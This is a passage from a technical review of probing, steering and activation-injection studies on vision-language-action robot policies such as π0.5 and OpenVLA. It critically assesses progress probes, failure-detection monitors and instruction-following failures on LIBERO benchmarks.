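They next trained a new probe at layer 10 on both ordinary runs and runs with swapped instructions, labelling the swapped runs "no progress". This probe distinguished the two, but its R² on ordinary runs was only 0.33. The team call this strong decodability, although their definition requires a probe to pass such a test without retraining. The result supports the narrower claim that layer 10 activations contain some information about whether the instruction fits what is happening in the scene.

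The policy did not act on that information. When the team changed the fruit named in the instruction and let π0.5 control the arm, the arm reached for the original fruit in all 10 episodes. When they kept the instruction but swapped the target with another object, the arm grasped the target in 3 of 18 episodes and otherwise went to the old location. A progress probe that ignores the instruction could show steady progress in all 10 episodes with the changed instruction, even though the robot was fetching the wrong fruit.

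Steering along the progress direction also failed. The team edited layer 0 so that the probe's progress estimate increased by a fifth of the task. Estimates from progress probes at the later layers did not shift to match, and the resulting actions did not resemble those from later in the demonstration. The team tested only one direction, one layer and one strength, so π0.5 may still use progress information in another form.

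### Success in VLA models and ordinary image encoders

Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, trained probes on 1,400 runs of LIBERO-Goal tasks, some successful and some failed. In a successful run of length T, the target at step t was

v = 0.99^(T − 1 − t)

which is 1 at the last step and 0.37 a hundred steps earlier. In a failed run the target was always 0. The probe therefore had to predict both whether the run would succeed and how soon.

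| Input to the probe | R², new runs of familiar tasks | R², new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| π0.5 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| DINOv2 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| CLIP | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Random projection | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| π0 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Proprioception | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Share of the run completed | 0.03 | 0.03 |

DINOv2 and CLIP, which have had no robot training, score within 0.09 of the VLA models on familiar tasks and within 0.05 on new ones, so robot training may have added little. The backbone's language model may also have added little, since the best features in π0.5 came from its vision encoder, as did the best ones in OpenVLA for new tasks. On another simulated benchmark, RobotWin, probes on π0.5 reached an R² of up to 0.87 on familiar tasks but fell to about −0.9 on new ones.

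The share of the run completed predicts success poorly, but the probe could still be relying on the number of elapsed steps. Most successful runs ended within 150 steps, while the limit was 300, so nearly every frame after step 150 belongs to a failed run. The share completed doesn't capture this, because it is the same at step 200 of 300 as at step 100 of 150. Zhang and colleagues list time remaining as a second baseline, but they define it as one minus the share completed, so it adds no information and scores the same.

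Their next test is much better at ruling out elapsed time as an explanation. They formed 4,605 pairs of frames whose targets differed by at least 0.2, and checked whether the probe gave the higher score to the frame with the higher target. Both frames in a pair came from the same task and time step, so neither the task nor the elapsed time could help the probe. The main π0.5 probe ordered 94.2 percent of the pairs correctly, and the average over ten variants was 92.2 percent, compared with 50 percent when the team shuffled the labels.

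The probe may still have succeeded by detecting how far each robot had got. At step 100, one arm may already be pushing the plate while another is still hovering beside it, and the first run is more likely to succeed soon. This difference in progress is useful information, but it is visible in the image. The team report the paired results for π0.5 but not for DINOv2 or CLIP, so we don't know whether an ordinary image encoder would do as well.

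They also swapped the instructions while keeping the pictures. A success probe should then give a lower score, since the scene no longer matches the goal. One π0.5 probe scored the original instruction higher in only 53.7 percent of pairs, and in two other variants the wrong instruction scored slightly higher on average. Like the first progress probe, these probes relied mostly on the scene's appearance.

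Finally, the team used the probe to choose π0.5's actions. At each decision, π0.5 proposed 16 action sequences, and the simulator carried out the first five actions in each. The probe then scored the resulting scenes.

| Task | π0.5's usual choice | Random choice among 16 | Choice with the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the plate | 26.7% | 33.7% | 44.3% |
| Put the wine bottle on the rack | 35.7% | 36.0% | 44.0% |

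On a third task, opening a drawer, the method made almost no difference. The choices also depended on the simulator as well as the probe. If any sequence completed the task in the simulator, the system chose among the successful ones. Otherwise, it added the simulator's reward to the probe's score. The comparison with random choice therefore measures the combined effect of the probe and the simulator. It also doesn't show that π0.5 uses the probe's information, because an outside program made the selection.

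### Failure alarms and the length of a run

In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj and colleagues turned the progress probe into a failure alarm for π0.5. The alarm compares the decoded share of the task that remains, ẑ, with the share that should remain at step t of an average successful run:

s = ẑ − (1 − t/μ)

If s rises above a threshold, the robot is behind schedule. The probe learns only from successful runs. It takes 0.026 milliseconds to compute, compared with 550 milliseconds for a separate vision-language model.

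This formula includes elapsed time, so even a useless probe that always output 0.5 would produce a score of t/μ − 0.5, which rises whatever the robot does. The team scores each run by its highest s. If successful runs stop at success and failed runs continue to a time limit, the failed runs will have higher scores simply because they last longer.

The team compared their monitor with several others on 600 simulated runs. SAFE-MLP is a small neural network trained on π0.5's activations with examples of failure. FAIL-Detect flags unusual images, using DINO features in this test, and ACE, a part of the method FIPER, flags uncertain actions. These are the AUROC scores:

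| Monitor | Trained on failures | Whole runs | Single moments | Single moments, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | no | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| SAFE-MLP | yes | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| FAIL-Detect on images | no | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| ACE | no | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The progress probe's main strength is that it works equally well on tasks it wasn't trained on, whereas the image-based monitor gets much worse. Ordinary image features did better on single moments in familiar tasks. The team did not test a baseline that used only elapsed time, but the decoded progress clearly matters to some extent, since the same formula gave different results with different activations. With π0.5's activations, the probe predicted progress with an R² of 0.83 and classified whole runs with an AUROC of 0.93. With activations from PaliGemma, π0.5's original backbone, the figures were 0.69 and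 0.88.

Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute this difference to training on robot actions. But their version of π0.5 had also been trained on 5,000 VLABench demonstrations, so it had far more exposure to images of these scenes than PaliGemma did. That exposure could explain part of the gap.

On a real robot arm, the team report an AUROC of 0.78 for single moments, based on 120 runs of six tasks. The average of the six task scores is lower, at 0.72. The score for pouring coffee beans was 0.26, which is worse than guessing, when the training data included that task, and 0.84 when they did not. The scores for individual tasks are very uncertain because each task had only 20 runs.

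With the threshold set for 5 percent false alarms, the simulated monitor raised its alarms late. It had caught none of the failures a quarter of the way through the run, 19 percent by halfway and 64 percent by the end. On average, it detected a failure after 60 percent of the run. The team marked by hand when each failure began, but they report detection times as a share of the run, so the figures do not show how much warning an operator would get. In the LIBERO-Goal runs described above, most successes ended by step 150 and the limit was 300 steps, so a timer that raised an alarm at step 150 would catch every failure that ran to the limit, and would do so halfway through the run.

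*EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared a stopwatch with published failure monitors. Using the same calibration and alarm rules as the monitor FIPER, the stopwatch matched or beat FIPER on four of five tasks. On the PushT task, its balanced accuracy was 0.971, compared with 0.712 for FIPER. In 816 new episodes run with GR00T N1.7, changing only the rule for when an episode ends raised the stopwatch's balanced accuracy from 0.500 to 0.965.

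FIPER did better when the score also rewarded early alarms. On that score, the stopwatch never significantly beat FIPER and was clearly worse on two tasks, because it can only raise an alarm after most successful runs would have ended.

A fairer test compares only runs that are still going at the same step, where elapsed time alone gives a balanced accuracy of exactly 0.5. Under this test, FIPER beat chance on some tasks a quarter of the way through but never on PushT. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) recommends the same comparison after finding the problem in its own data. On 500 LIBERO-Spatial episodes, two monitors separated successes from failures perfectly (AUROC 1.000) when the test used whole runs of unequal length.

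In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) tried to detect the moments just before a failure. They covered part of OpenVLA's camera image with a black rectangle, which cut its success rate on five LIBERO-Long tasks from 57 to 17 percent. Within the failed runs, a linear probe at layer 16 distinguished the last 15 steps before the failure from earlier steps with an AUROC of 0.972. A monitor that measured how much OpenVLA's actions varied under slight changes to the image had an AUROC of 0.496.

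Comparing moments within failed runs removes the difference in length between failures and successes, but a probe can still use elapsed time, because the steps just before a failure come later than the other steps. Where no specific error occurred, Mahato and Ren counted the time limit as the moment of failure, so in those runs elapsed time identifies the last 15 steps exactly. They also trained and tested the probe on the same tasks and starting positions. When they shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it, the AUROC fell to 0.689. In runs with normal images, the alarm went off 3.3 times per episode.

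Signs of failure may also appear in the part of the model that produces movements. In *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yang and Mokalla trained probes on π0.5's action expert to read movement direction and gripper state. The direction probe's confidence was their best predictor of failure on LIBERO, and the gripper probe was weaker. Probes trained on random labels did not predict failure as well, so the signal depended on meaningful direction labels.

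The most direct evidence on warning time comes from *FailureSpot* (2026), which trains a monitor for OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST with labels for the moment of failure in 15 percent of the data. At the monitor's most accurate setting, the average alarm time is earlier than the average time at which failures begin, but in an individual run the alarm may still come after the failure has begun.

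## The instructed object: readable but often not followed

A failure alarm may miss a robot that smoothly puts the wrong object in the basket. Jiang and colleagues provoked this error by changing one noun in the instruction without changing the scene. They checked which object the arm reached for and whether a probe could still decode the newly named object.

### A new request in a familiar scene

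Each of the ten LIBERO-Object scenes contains a basket and six objects that the robot can pick up. In the training data, each scene has only one instruction, such as "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket". Jiang and colleagues asked for another object on the same table, such as the milk. Each of these objects is the target in another LIBERO-Object task, so the models had training examples of picking it up, but in a different scene.

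They tested π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which also learn to predict video. They repeated the test with π0.5 and GR00T in six real scenes.

| Setting | Model | Heads for old target | Heads for new target | Completes old task | Completes new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object | π0.5 | 86.5% | 13.0% | 69.5% | 11.5% |
| LIBERO-Object | GR00T N1.7 | 96.5% | 1.3% | 90.9% | 0.5% |
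| LIBERO-Object | FastWAM | 98.3% | 0.5% | 95.0% | 0.0% |
| LIBERO-Object | LingBot-VA | 96.3% | 1.8% | 84.4% | 1.3% |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 80.8% | 10.8% | 74.2% | 5.8% |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 94.2% | 4.2% | 90.8% | 3.3% |

The new noun did affect π0.5's movements, even when the model headed for the old target. In those trials, it completed the old task only about four fifths of the time, compared with 98.2 percent of the LIBERO-Object tasks under the original instructions.

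*When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) had already reported such failures on LIBERO-CF, a benchmark that gives alternative instructions for LIBERO scenes. In *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (2026), a policy given changed instructions in its training layouts committed to the wrong object in 70.0 percent of episodes.

The effect of language depends heavily on the tasks. Jiang and colleagues also replaced the objects in the instruction with random nouns, or the whole instruction with a random sentence like "Please inspect the purple volcano carefully", and measured how often the robot still completed the original task.

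| Suite | Instruction | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object | original | 98.2% | 98.5% |
| LIBERO-Object | random nouns | 96.6% | 94.4% |
| LIBERO-Object | random sentence | 64.9% | 52.8% |
| LIBERO-Goal | original | 98.0% | 97.5% |
| LIBERO-Goal | random nouns | 81.5% | 75.2% |
| LIBERO-Goal | random sentence | 11.7% | 4.0% |

All ten LIBERO-Goal tasks share one scene, so the camera image cannot indicate which task to do. In LIBERO-Object, where the image can indicate the task, both models completed more than half of the tasks without any useful instruction.

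### Reading the word back

For the probes, Jiang and colleagues paired each of the ten scenes with each of its six objects as the named target, giving 60 scene-target pairs. The real scenes gave another 36. They ran the model once per pair, averaged the activations of the instruction tokens at each layer, and trained one linear probe to identify the named object and another to identify the scene. On held-out pairs, the object probe was essentially perfect for both π0.5 and GR00T, before and after fine-tuning, and the scene probe was nearly as accurate.

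A probe could get the object right just by reading the word back. All the instructions are identical except for the object's name, so the average at layer 0 is

h = (sum of the shared words' vectors + sum of the name's vectors) / number of tokens

This average is the same for "milk" in every scene and different for "ketchup". Each of the ten objects appears in six of the 60 pairs. When the test set contains "milk" in one scene, the training set almost certainly contains "milk" in another, with the same layer-0 vector. A linear probe would therefore identify the instructed object perfectly before the backbone had processed anything.

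The result still supports Jiang and colleagues' modest conclusion that fine-tuning did not erase the object's name from the instruction tokens, so a complete loss of the name there cannot explain why the arm goes elsewhere. Grant, Zhao and Wang report a similar gap between decodable prompts and behaviour in π0.5. But the probe does not test whether the model has connected the word "milk" with the carton in the picture. To test that, researchers could train a probe to predict the named object's location and apply it to scenes where the objects have moved. ProbeAct's probe did recover positions during failed attempts, but its output did not identify which object was at each position.

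The scene probe is more informative because the instruction tokens contain no camera information at layer 0. If a probe can identify the scene from these tokens at a later layer, attention must have copied visual information into them.

### What attention and the action lens add

The probe reads the instruction tokens, but the movements come from another part of the network. To see whether the changed word reaches that part, Jiang and colleagues used what they call an action lens. They took the activations of the action tokens at an intermediate layer and applied the model's own final output step to them. This gives a rough estimate of the action the model would produce if it stopped at that layer. They compared the estimates under the original and changed instructions, with the same image and the same starting noise:

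D = average of (estimate with changed instruction − estimate with original instruction)²

D was smallest when the new noun named something absent from the scene, larger when it named another visible object, and generally largest for a random sentence. The instruction therefore affects how the models compute the action, which the probe alone could not show. But D does not record direction, so an estimate that moves 2 centimetres towards the milk gives the same value as one that moves 2 centimetres away from it. The ordering also comes from a single successful run per model.

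The team then estimated how much each input contributes to the action. For every action token, they summed what it received through attention from each input token, across all layers and heads, and compared the lengths of the resulting vectors. For π0.5, the instruction's share was 25.6 to 27.9 percent in LIBERO, about 1.7 percent in the two-arm benchmark RoboTwin, and 9.7 percent on the real robot. For GR00T, the share was between 12 and 23.4 percent.

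They describe these contributions as weak, but a quarter is a large share for so few tokens. A LIBERO-Object instruction has about ten tokens, while π0.5's two camera images have 512. The share is also a poor guide to how much the robot depends on language. It varied by only about two percentage points within LIBERO, although random sentences reduced π0.5's success by 88 percent on LIBERO-Goal but only 15 percent on LIBERO-Long.

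The most direct evidence about visual attention is one example from π0.5. When the instruction changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, attention from the target's name stayed on the tomato sauce, and the arm grasped it.

To examine what distinguishes the instruction vectors from one another, Jiang and colleagues also split them into 12 components and calculated how much of each component's variance only the scene could explain, and how much only the named object could explain. From layer 2 onwards, fine-tuning increased the scene's share and reduced the object's share in all 12 components. This is consistent with a policy that relies on the scene, but a feature can matter to a network while explaining little variance. Jiang and colleagues do not claim that this change causes the failures.

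### Following the scene or a location from training

The old target is where it was in the training data, so an arm that goes there may be responding to the scene, the object or a location associated with the instruction. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguished these possibilities by recording where the gripper first closed.

In their first test, they swapped the positions of the requested object and another object but kept the instruction the same. Five models closed the gripper at the requested object's old location in 796 of 800 episodes. π0.5 did so in 121 of 200 episodes and reached the moved object in 42. In 14 of these 42, the object had been moved to a spot where the targets of other tasks stand during training, so the arm might have gone there anyway.

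This test cannot separate the effect of the scene from that of the instruction, because both are associated with the same original location. In the second test, Zhang and colleagues kept the scene and asked for a different object. They chose five combinations in which the scene's usual target, the newly named object and the spot where that object had been in training were all in different places.

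| Model | Episodes | Scene's usual target | Named object's training location | Named object itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 |

The first three models mostly acted on the scene rather than the instruction. The instruction did redirect the arm in the π models, but to where the named object had been in training. Zhang and colleagues call this an instruction shortcut.

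### Why the two studies of π0.5 disagree

Jiang and colleagues found that π0.5 mostly follows the scene, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that it mostly follows the instruction to an outdated location. In a separate test with ten changed requests in LIBERO-Object scenes, Zhang and colleagues found that it got the right object only 13.0 percent of the time, the same rate that Jiang and colleagues found. Most of the successes in this test came from one request, for the alphabet soup, which was probably at its training location in that scene, so some of them may be due to the instruction shortcut.

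The choice of tasks explains part of the disagreement about the remaining trials. LIBERO-Object has only two training locations for its targets, about 22 centimetres apart. The distances that Zhang and colleagues list imply that five of the ten objects share each location, with the milk and the ketchup at the same one. If the instruction in the ketchup scene names the milk and the arm goes to the milk's training location, it reaches the ketchup. Jiang and colleagues would count this as heading for the old target, whereas Zhang and colleagues left out such combinations.

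In the scenes that Jiang and colleagues list, one target can be replaced by another in 50 ways, and in 20 of these the old and new targets share a training location. If π0.5 always followed the instruction shortcut and every replacement had the same number of trials, it would head for the old target in 40 percent of trials. In Zhang and colleagues' second test, it went to the scene's usual target in 18 percent of episodes. Applying that rate to the other 30 replacements raises the expected figure to about 51 percent, still far below 86.5 percent.

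Different scoring is unlikely to explain the rest. Jiang and colleagues judged which object the arm was heading for, while Zhang and colleagues used the first closing of the gripper, after which a robot can still pick up something else. But π0.5 completed the old task in 69.5 percent of Jiang and colleagues' trials, which is also more than 51 percent.

The remaining gap may come from a different checkpoint or from settings in the evaluation code. Zhang and colleagues used the publicly released LIBERO version of π0.5. Jiang and colleagues do not name their checkpoint, but they used public ones where available, so it was probably the same. If Jiang and colleagues published separate results for the 30 replacements with different training locations, readers could see whether the arm followed the scene in those cases.

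The training data explain why either shortcut can develop. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, describe this in terms of conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the task T that remains once one cue is known. For LIBERO-Object,

H(T | instruction) ≈ 0 and H(T | scene) ≈ 0

When the scene and the instruction each identify the task, training does not penalise a policy that ignores one of them. In LIBERO-Goal, all ten tasks share the same scene, which leaves log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, of uncertainty about the task, so a policy has to use the instruction.

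Behaviour differs between the suites as this account predicts. OpenVLA-OFT followed the scene in every episode of the second test above, but *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites a LIBERO-Goal experiment in which it completed the newly requested task in 97 percent of episodes. Jang and colleagues found that the instruction determined which task GR00T N1.7 carried out in LIBERO-Goal, although GR00T almost always followed the scene in LIBERO-Object.

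Even in LIBERO-Goal, the robot may only be choosing among the ten tasks it was trained on. When the instructions described impossible actions, the two versions of GR00T that Jang and colleagues tested still completed one of the trained tasks in 61 to 73 percent of episodes. When Chen and colleagues altered LIBERO-Goal instructions, π0.5 often carried out a different trained task.

Chen and colleagues also tested the explanation by changing the training data. They added demonstrations in which the scene was mirrored or shifted, so that the same instruction required a different movement, and trained the model on matching pairs. π0.5's average success after objects swapped places rose from 36 to 59 percent. On a real arm, with the number of demonstrations held constant, success at new positions rose from 3 to 35 of 40 trials. Adding variety alone was not enough. Mirroring LIBERO-Object scenes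 from front to back changed the image too little to show which movement was right, and success on the ordinary tasks fell from 94 to 24 percent.

### Two routes from the instruction to the arm

π0.5 sometimes reached a moved object, so Zhang and colleagues asked whether it could locate the named object in the picture. They measured attention from the name's tokens to the object's part of the main camera image. After the object moved, this attention was 6.4 times the image average in π0.5, compared with 0.8 times in π0. The difference was already present before fine-tuning on LIBERO.

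In π0.5, the instruction can affect the movement by two routes. In what Zhang and colleagues call the grounding pathway, image tokens attend to the object's name, and action tokens then attend to the image tokens. In the direct pathway, action tokens attend to the instruction itself. The team could switch off either route alone by blocking the relevant attention connections. They ran 200 episodes with swapped objects for each condition and did not count reaches to an object that had landed on the other training location.

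| Condition | Reaches moved object | Goes to training location | Completes task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Grounding pathway blocked | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct pathway blocked | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both blocked | 4 | 86 | 8 |

π0.5 therefore does use information about where the named object is, but the direct pathway often pulls the arm elsewhere. This is stronger evidence than probe accuracy because blocking a route changed what the robot did. When the objects stood in their usual places, the arm reached the right one in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct pathway blocked. Ordinary LIBERO scores would not reveal the conflict, because both routes lead to the same place.

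The team also gave the two routes different instructions. In one task, the image tokens received the request for orange juice while the action tokens received a request for a second object. The gripper first closed at the second object's training location in 16 of 50 episodes. It never did so when both routes received the orange juice request.

These results are evidence against simply giving the instruction more weight. *When Vision Overrides Language* proposes Counterfactual Action Guidance, which amplifies the difference between the model's predictions with and without the instruction. It helped with the orange juice, but reduced successful reaches for the alphabet soup from 21 to 5 out of 50. The method had strengthened the shortcut along with the useful signal, so the gripper usually closed on the butter, which stood where the soup had been in training.

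Zhang and colleagues instead adjust the two routes separately. If v is the direction in which π0.5 would normally change its planned movement, they use

v_new = v + 5 · v_grounding − v_direct

where each of the last two terms is the difference that blocking the corresponding route makes to v. For the grounding term, they block only the main camera's access to object names. On swapped LIBERO-Object scenes, the share of episodes in which the arm reached the requested object rose from 22.0 to 52.6 percent, and task success rose from 16.6 to 40.8 percent. Success on the ordinary LIBERO tasks fell slightly, from 96.7 to 95.2 percent. The extra calculations lengthened each query from about 0.16 to 0.25 seconds.

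The method did not help with the BBQ sauce, whose name drew little attention to the right object. Jiang and colleagues' attention example also uses the BBQ sauce, so it may be an unusually weak case.

### Where an edit changes OpenVLA's goal

In *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, Srivastava and Aqlan (2026) looked for the layers and tokens through which the instruction affects OpenVLA's action on LIBERO-Goal.

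They processed the same image with two instructions, c and d. Then they copied activations from the d run into the c run at selected tokens and measured the effect on the first action token. The score is 0 if the output stays the same as under c and 1 if it changes to the output under d. Copying activations at the instruction tokens gave a score of 0.94 at layer 8 but only 0.18 from layer 16 onwards. At the last prompt token, which produces the first action token, the score rose from 0.04 at layer 8 to 0.77 from layer 16 onwards. Most of the information that determines the first action token therefore moves from the instruction tokens to the last token between layers 12 and 16.

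They next tried to make the robot carry out a different task.

| Edit | Layer | Runs redirected |
|---|---|---|
| Add a fixed vector to the instruction tokens | 8 | 12 of 18 |
| Add fixed vectors, or copy activations only before the first action token | 12 to 20 | 0 of 158 |
| Copy activations at every action token as well | 16 | 7 of 18 |
| Copy activations at every action token as well | 24 | 15 of 18 |

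OpenVLA produces its seven action numbers one after another, so copying activations only before the first action token fails. At layer 16, changing the activation at the last prompt token almost completely changed the first number but barely affected the next five. OpenVLA can still attend to the original instruction when it generates those five numbers.

The experiment helps show where edits can work, but the successful edits do not establish that OpenVLA has a compact goal representation that an engineer can set at will. Editing the instruction tokens at layer 8 is close to changing the words of the prompt, and copying activations at every action token at layer 24 of 32 is close to replacing the action itself with the one the other instruction would have produced. The closed-loop tests were also small, and zero successes in 18 runs is compatible with a true success rate as high as 18 percent.

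### Internal and external monitors

Srivastava and Aqlan then used a goal probe to detect when the robot was doing something the operator did not want. The probe reads the last prompt token and estimates which of the ten tasks the robot will complete. If the current instruction does not allow that task, the monitor raises an alarm.

The first test used prohibitions such as "do not put the bowl on the stove". OpenVLA carried out the forbidden task in 95 of 120 runs and stalled in the other 25. A linear probe detected the word "not" with a balanced accuracy of 1.00 at layer 4 and 0.76 at layer 28, but the word had no measurable effect on which task the robot performed. None of the ten instructions used for fine-tuning contains a negation. The goal monitor flagged all 120 runs, including the 25 in which the robot stalled, so it did no better than a program that searches the instruction for "not".

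In the second test, the instruction changed during the run. OpenVLA followed the new instruction in 99 of 285 runs, stalled in 163 and completed a wrong task in 23. The monitor had to distinguish the runs in which the robot followed the new instruction from those in which it did not.

Srivastava and Aqlan measured this with AUROC, here the chance that a disobedient run gets a higher alarm score than an obedient one. Suppose three disobedient runs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two obedient runs score 0.5 and 0.2. The disobedient run scores higher in five of the six possible disobedient-obedient pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUROC depends only on how the runs are ranked, so it doesn't determine where to set the alarm threshold or how many false alarms will result.

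| Monitor | AUROC, all runs | AUROC within task pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Past rate for the task pair and time of the change | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Goal probe, layer 32 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| External probe on image and instruction | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Probe for whether the attempt will succeed | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Goal probe, layer 4 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Uncertainty of the action tokens | 0.77 | 0.59 |

The first monitor uses only the time of the instruction change and how often OpenVLA failed to follow the new instruction for the same pair of old and new tasks, with no observations of the robot. It has the highest score over all runs because the task pair alone is enough to separate changes that OpenVLA almost never followed from those it almost always followed. The rates ranged from 0 of 24 to 24 of 24.

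The last column removes this advantage by comparing only runs with the same old and new task. There the goal probe scores 0.88 and the simple prior 0.76. Because the data contain few task pairs, the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from −0.01 to 0.26. The evidence that the probe does better is therefore only suggestive. The prior also had an unfair advantage, since Srivastava and Aqlan calculated its rates from the same runs they tested it on.

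The external probe receives DINOv2 features of the camera image and a count of the words in the current instruction, but not OpenVLA's activations. Its score within task pairs is almost the same as the goal probe's, and the interval for the difference runs from −0.02 to 0.06. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that using the activations improves detection. The goal probe may detect a goal that drives the arm, or it may only compare the visible movement with the instruction, as an outside observer could.

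This tie matters for the choice of monitor. An external probe also works with models whose activations are not accessible, and its image encoder may not share the policy's errors. The internal probe needs no second image encoder, because it uses activations the policy has already computed. Srivastava and Aqlan trained both probes on OpenVLA's runs, so both need examples of how the monitored policy behaves.

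Internal access could still help before the arm has moved far enough to reveal its target. Srivastava and Aqlan scored the monitors 60 steps after the instruction changed, when much of the movement was already visible. Chen and colleagues provide some evidence from a single image per run, using 45 LIBERO-Goal runs in which an altered instruction led π0.5 to perform a different trained task. For each run, they compared the model's internal state with the states that the ten trained instructions produced for the same image. In 34 runs, the closest state belonged to the task the robot then performed, compared with 22 runs when they matched the instructions by their words alone. But word matching is a crude baseline, and an external language model that compared the instructions' meanings might do better.

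## Replacing activations to test what drives the arm

Activation injection replaces whole activation vectors with those from another run, whereas a steering edit only moves activations along one direction. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, used injection to test whether a policy responds to the objects in front of it or repeats a movement towards fixed places. Their study covers five VLA models and more than 420,000 rollouts. It also includes ACT, a small policy without language input, but ACT provides no comparison because injection had no effect at the point they chose.

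### One injected episode

Suppose task A is to push the plate and task B is to put the wine bottle on the rack. With π0.5, an injected episode works as follows:

1. The robot completes task A. At every step, the researchers save the activations of all 50 action tokens at layers 16 and 17 of the action expert. These are the last two of its 18 layers, counting from 0.
2. They set up the scene for task B and give the robot the instruction for task B.
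3. The model processes the new images and instruction as usual until layer 16. There, and again at layer 17, the saved activations from the same step of task A overwrite the new ones.
4. The model converts the result into movements, the arm moves, and the cycle repeats with the next saved step.

Grant and colleagues expected that a policy with a general concept of the task would adapt to the new scene, while a policy that replays coordinates would repeat the path from task A.

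For most of the π0.5 episodes, however, the scene was not new. Of the 1,968 episodes, 1,614 appear to come from LIBERO-Goal, whose ten tasks share one scene. The plate is in the same place in both tasks, so an arm heading for the plate looks the same as one heading for its recorded coordinates.

### Counting overrides

To decide which task the arm followed, Grant and colleagues compared its movement with the movements from normal runs of A and B:

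Δ = cos(injected, A) − cos(injected, B)

The cosine is 1 for two movements in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. Suppose A's movement is (1, 0), B's is (0, 1) and the injected run produces (0.9, 0.3). The cosines are 0.95 and 0.32, so Δ is 0.63 and the movement counts as A's. If both tasks begin with the same downward movement, Δ is close to zero and the comparison is uninformative. The override rate therefore leaves out ties, meaning cases where Δ lies between −0.05 and 0.05:

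override rate = share of cases with Δ > 0.05, among those with |Δ| > 0.05

The last column below counts every case and treats any Δ above zero as an override.

| Model | Episodes | Task B completed | Override rate | With ties included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 2.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 0.0% | 99.8% | 39.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 5.0% | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 0.0% | 57.0% | – |
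| SmolVLA | 720 | 0.0% | 52.1% | 52.1% |

Ties hardly matter for π0.5, where they make up 0.3 percent of steps. In X-VLA they make up 60 percent, so its 99.8 percent figure covers less than half of the steps. For GR00T, Grant and colleagues give a figure with ties only for a different measure, hand velocity, where it is 6.7 percent.

An arm that follows neither task should score about 50 percent with ties included. Grant and colleagues showed this in a control that replaced π0.5's activations with random vectors of the same length. The rate was 50 percent in a first set of 50 episodes and 45.5 percent in a second set of 200. An equally large disturbance does not make the arm follow task A, so the content of the recorded activations matters.

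The two lowest rates should also be compared with this chance level. SmolVLA's 52.1 percent averages 78.6 percent for injection into its action expert and 25.6 percent for injection into its backbone. Backbone injection mostly made the arm stall. GR00T's rate ranged from 85.6 percent on LIBERO-Goal to 33.3 percent on LIBERO-Long. Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's resistance to its expert alternating between attending to the backbone and to its own tokens. But the intervention was also weaker in SmolVLA, because for technical reasons they replaced only the output of each layer's feed-forward block and left the rest of the activation unchanged.

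The override rate can be high even if the arm did not retrace A's path. When Grant and colleagues shuffled the saved steps of task A, the rate for π0.5 fell only from 100 to 87 percent, although commands in a random order cannot reproduce a path. They also compared the shapes of the hand's paths, allowing for differences in timing. The injected path was closer to A's than to B's in 90.7 percent of episodes on LIBERO-Goal and 86.4 percent on LIBERO-Spatial, but in only 45.8 percent of 24 episodes on LIBERO-Long.

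### The test on a real arm

Grant and colleagues then fine-tuned π0.5 to control a UR10e, an industrial robot arm, on seven tabletop tasks. It completed 76.2 percent of normal attempts. For the injection test they used two of the tasks, putting a plush toy in a bowl and stacking a grey block on a blue one. These are the numbers of trials in which the arm performed the recorded task instead of the requested one:

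| What replaces the activations | Blocks recorded, toy requested | Toy recorded, blocks requested |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded activations | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| Nothing | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random vectors of equal length | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

In the eight failures with the toy, the arm first reached for the toy and did something else only after failing to grasp it.

In another 50 trials, the object sat 10 to 15 centimetres from its position in the recorded task. With activations from that task injected, the arm went to the old position every time and closed its gripper on empty air. When two blocks had swapped places, the arm stacked them smoothly but in the wrong colour order. Without injection, the same policy reached the displaced object.

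### A movement programme or a recording

Grant and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned VLA models contain "coordinate-bound motor programs". In their account, the scene determines which programme runs, and the action expert carries it out by moving the arm towards fixed places in the workspace.

The injection results for π0.5 have a simpler explanation. After layer 17, the model only has to convert the activations into v, the direction in which each of the ten flow-matching steps of size δ changes the planned movement. If the activations come from the recording at all ten steps, so does v, whatever the camera shows. With ε_A as the noise in the recorded run and ε_B as the noise in the new one, the result is

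movement = ε_B + Σ δ · v_A = movement_A + (ε_B − ε_A)

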